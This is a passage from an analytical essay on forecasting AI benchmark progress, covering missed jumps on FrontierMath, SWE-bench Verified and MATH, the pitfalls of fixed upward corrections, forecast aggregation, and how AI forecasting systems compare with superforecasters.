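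| o3 raises the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, December 2024 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 | No, against a Metaculus median of 65.7% |
| o3 reaches 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, December 2024 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | No, against a median of 88% |
| o3 scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | Nobody wins the grand prize in 2025 | No |

In the three cases where the target was reached, a large company was working on a new method that had plenty of room for improvement. Zen had no large company behind it. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were already near 87%, the share of problems that at least one model had solved, and the ARC rules kept the companies out. FrontierMath had both a new method and rich companies, however, and still fell short of the forecast. This explanation also came after the results, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on it heavily.

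Signs of a jump can also come too late. Zen reached 7 dan three months after AlphaGo secretly beat Fan Hui, so Zen's result could help someone forecast the Lee match but not the win over Fan. In 2021, people forecasting MATH scores had no sign of a jump on the test itself, where the record was 6.9%. Before the 2025 Olympiad the signs were misleading, because public models did badly on the new problems and the market price fell days before the gold results.

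The rows come from episodes that people wrote about, so many small gains that led nowhere are surely missing. If such a sign appeared for three quarters of the targets that were reached and a quarter of those that weren't, seeing it would triple the odds, raising a 10% forecast to 25%. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportions.

### Forecasting too much after a surprise

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, who answered after o3 raised the FrontierMath record, overestimated the score by about 10 points, and the Metaculus median in February 2025 was 25 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected performance to saturate quickly because it was on the steep part of the S-curve, but the score levelled off below the ceiling.

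Steinhardt allowed for jumps by assuming that progress would slow afterwards, as it had on earlier benchmarks. Scores on one test he looked at rose from 67% to 86% within a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. For MATH he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, close to the actual 55%. For MMLU he estimated an earlier pace of 1.2 points a month and assumed 75% of that, but the record sped up to about 1.6 points a month. A slowdown is also unlikely while scores are still near zero. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

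### Why not simply raise every forecast?

If forecasters usually expect too little, one possible correction is to add a fixed number of points to every forecast. The Hypermind crowd's four forecasts for June 2022 were too low by 11.6 points on average. The table shows the effect of adding 11.6 points to later median forecasts.

| Later forecasts | Average error as made | Average error with 11.6 points added |
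|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, MATH and MMLU, June 2023 | 9.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Steinhardt, the same questions | 3.9 points | 11.1 points |
| Metaculus crowd, the same questions | 4.4 points | 11.6 points |
| AI 2025 survey, four benchmarks | 10.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Expert panel, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 9.7 points | 1.9 points |

The correction helps forecasters who hadn't already adjusted but nearly triples the error of those who had. In the AI 2025 survey it makes almost no difference overall, because it fixes the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench but raises the one for SWE-bench Verified to 99.6%. Forecasters should correct for their own record rather than the field's, though even this can make a forecast worse. Steinhardt gave his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, then raised his MATH median from 71% to 73% to be closer to the Metaculus crowd, but the result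 was 69.6%.

Shifting all forecasts toward faster progress would do even more harm outside benchmarks. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, forecasters expected too much progress in computing power and too many research papers. Alexander judged the researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall. Widening the tail avoids most of this problem because it hardly moves the median.

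### Methods that people have tested

Combining forecasts is the method with the best evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, in the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. Adding more forecasters may not help, though, as Prieto found no correlation between a question's log score and the number of people who had forecast it. The AI questions were also hard, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' resolved numerical questions.

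To allow for jumps, it may be better to average forecasters' probabilities than to take their median, which doesn't reflect the views of a minority who expect something unusual. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for example, the median expert expected a record of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. The average of n people's probabilities is always at least 1/n of the highest, so its log score can't be more than log₂ n bits worse than that of the best forecaster in the group.

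There is much less evidence on training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. It says machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment. But that claim rests largely on Steinhardt's own two forecasts and on tournament experts who were not the researchers he had talked to a year earlier.

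AI systems are the newest option. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values mean only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

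Live contests also suggest that human and AI forecasters are closely matched. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer round.

Critics argue that some of the systems mostly repeat market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI can see the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but an independent calculation supports the concern. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none beat the price by more than chance would explain, and neither did the superforecasters' median.

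A system that followed the market would have repeated its mistakes, including the fall in the Olympiad price just before the gold medals. Matching superforecasters is also a low standard here, since they gave those medals a 2.3% chance. AI systems may be weaker in this area than in others. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on Metaculus questions, and all had worse Brier scores on science and technology than on politics. The science questions may have been harder, though, and the models are now old.

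ForecastBench has so far collected single probabilities, which can't show whether a system gives enough weight to unusually high benchmark scores. The institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecasts.
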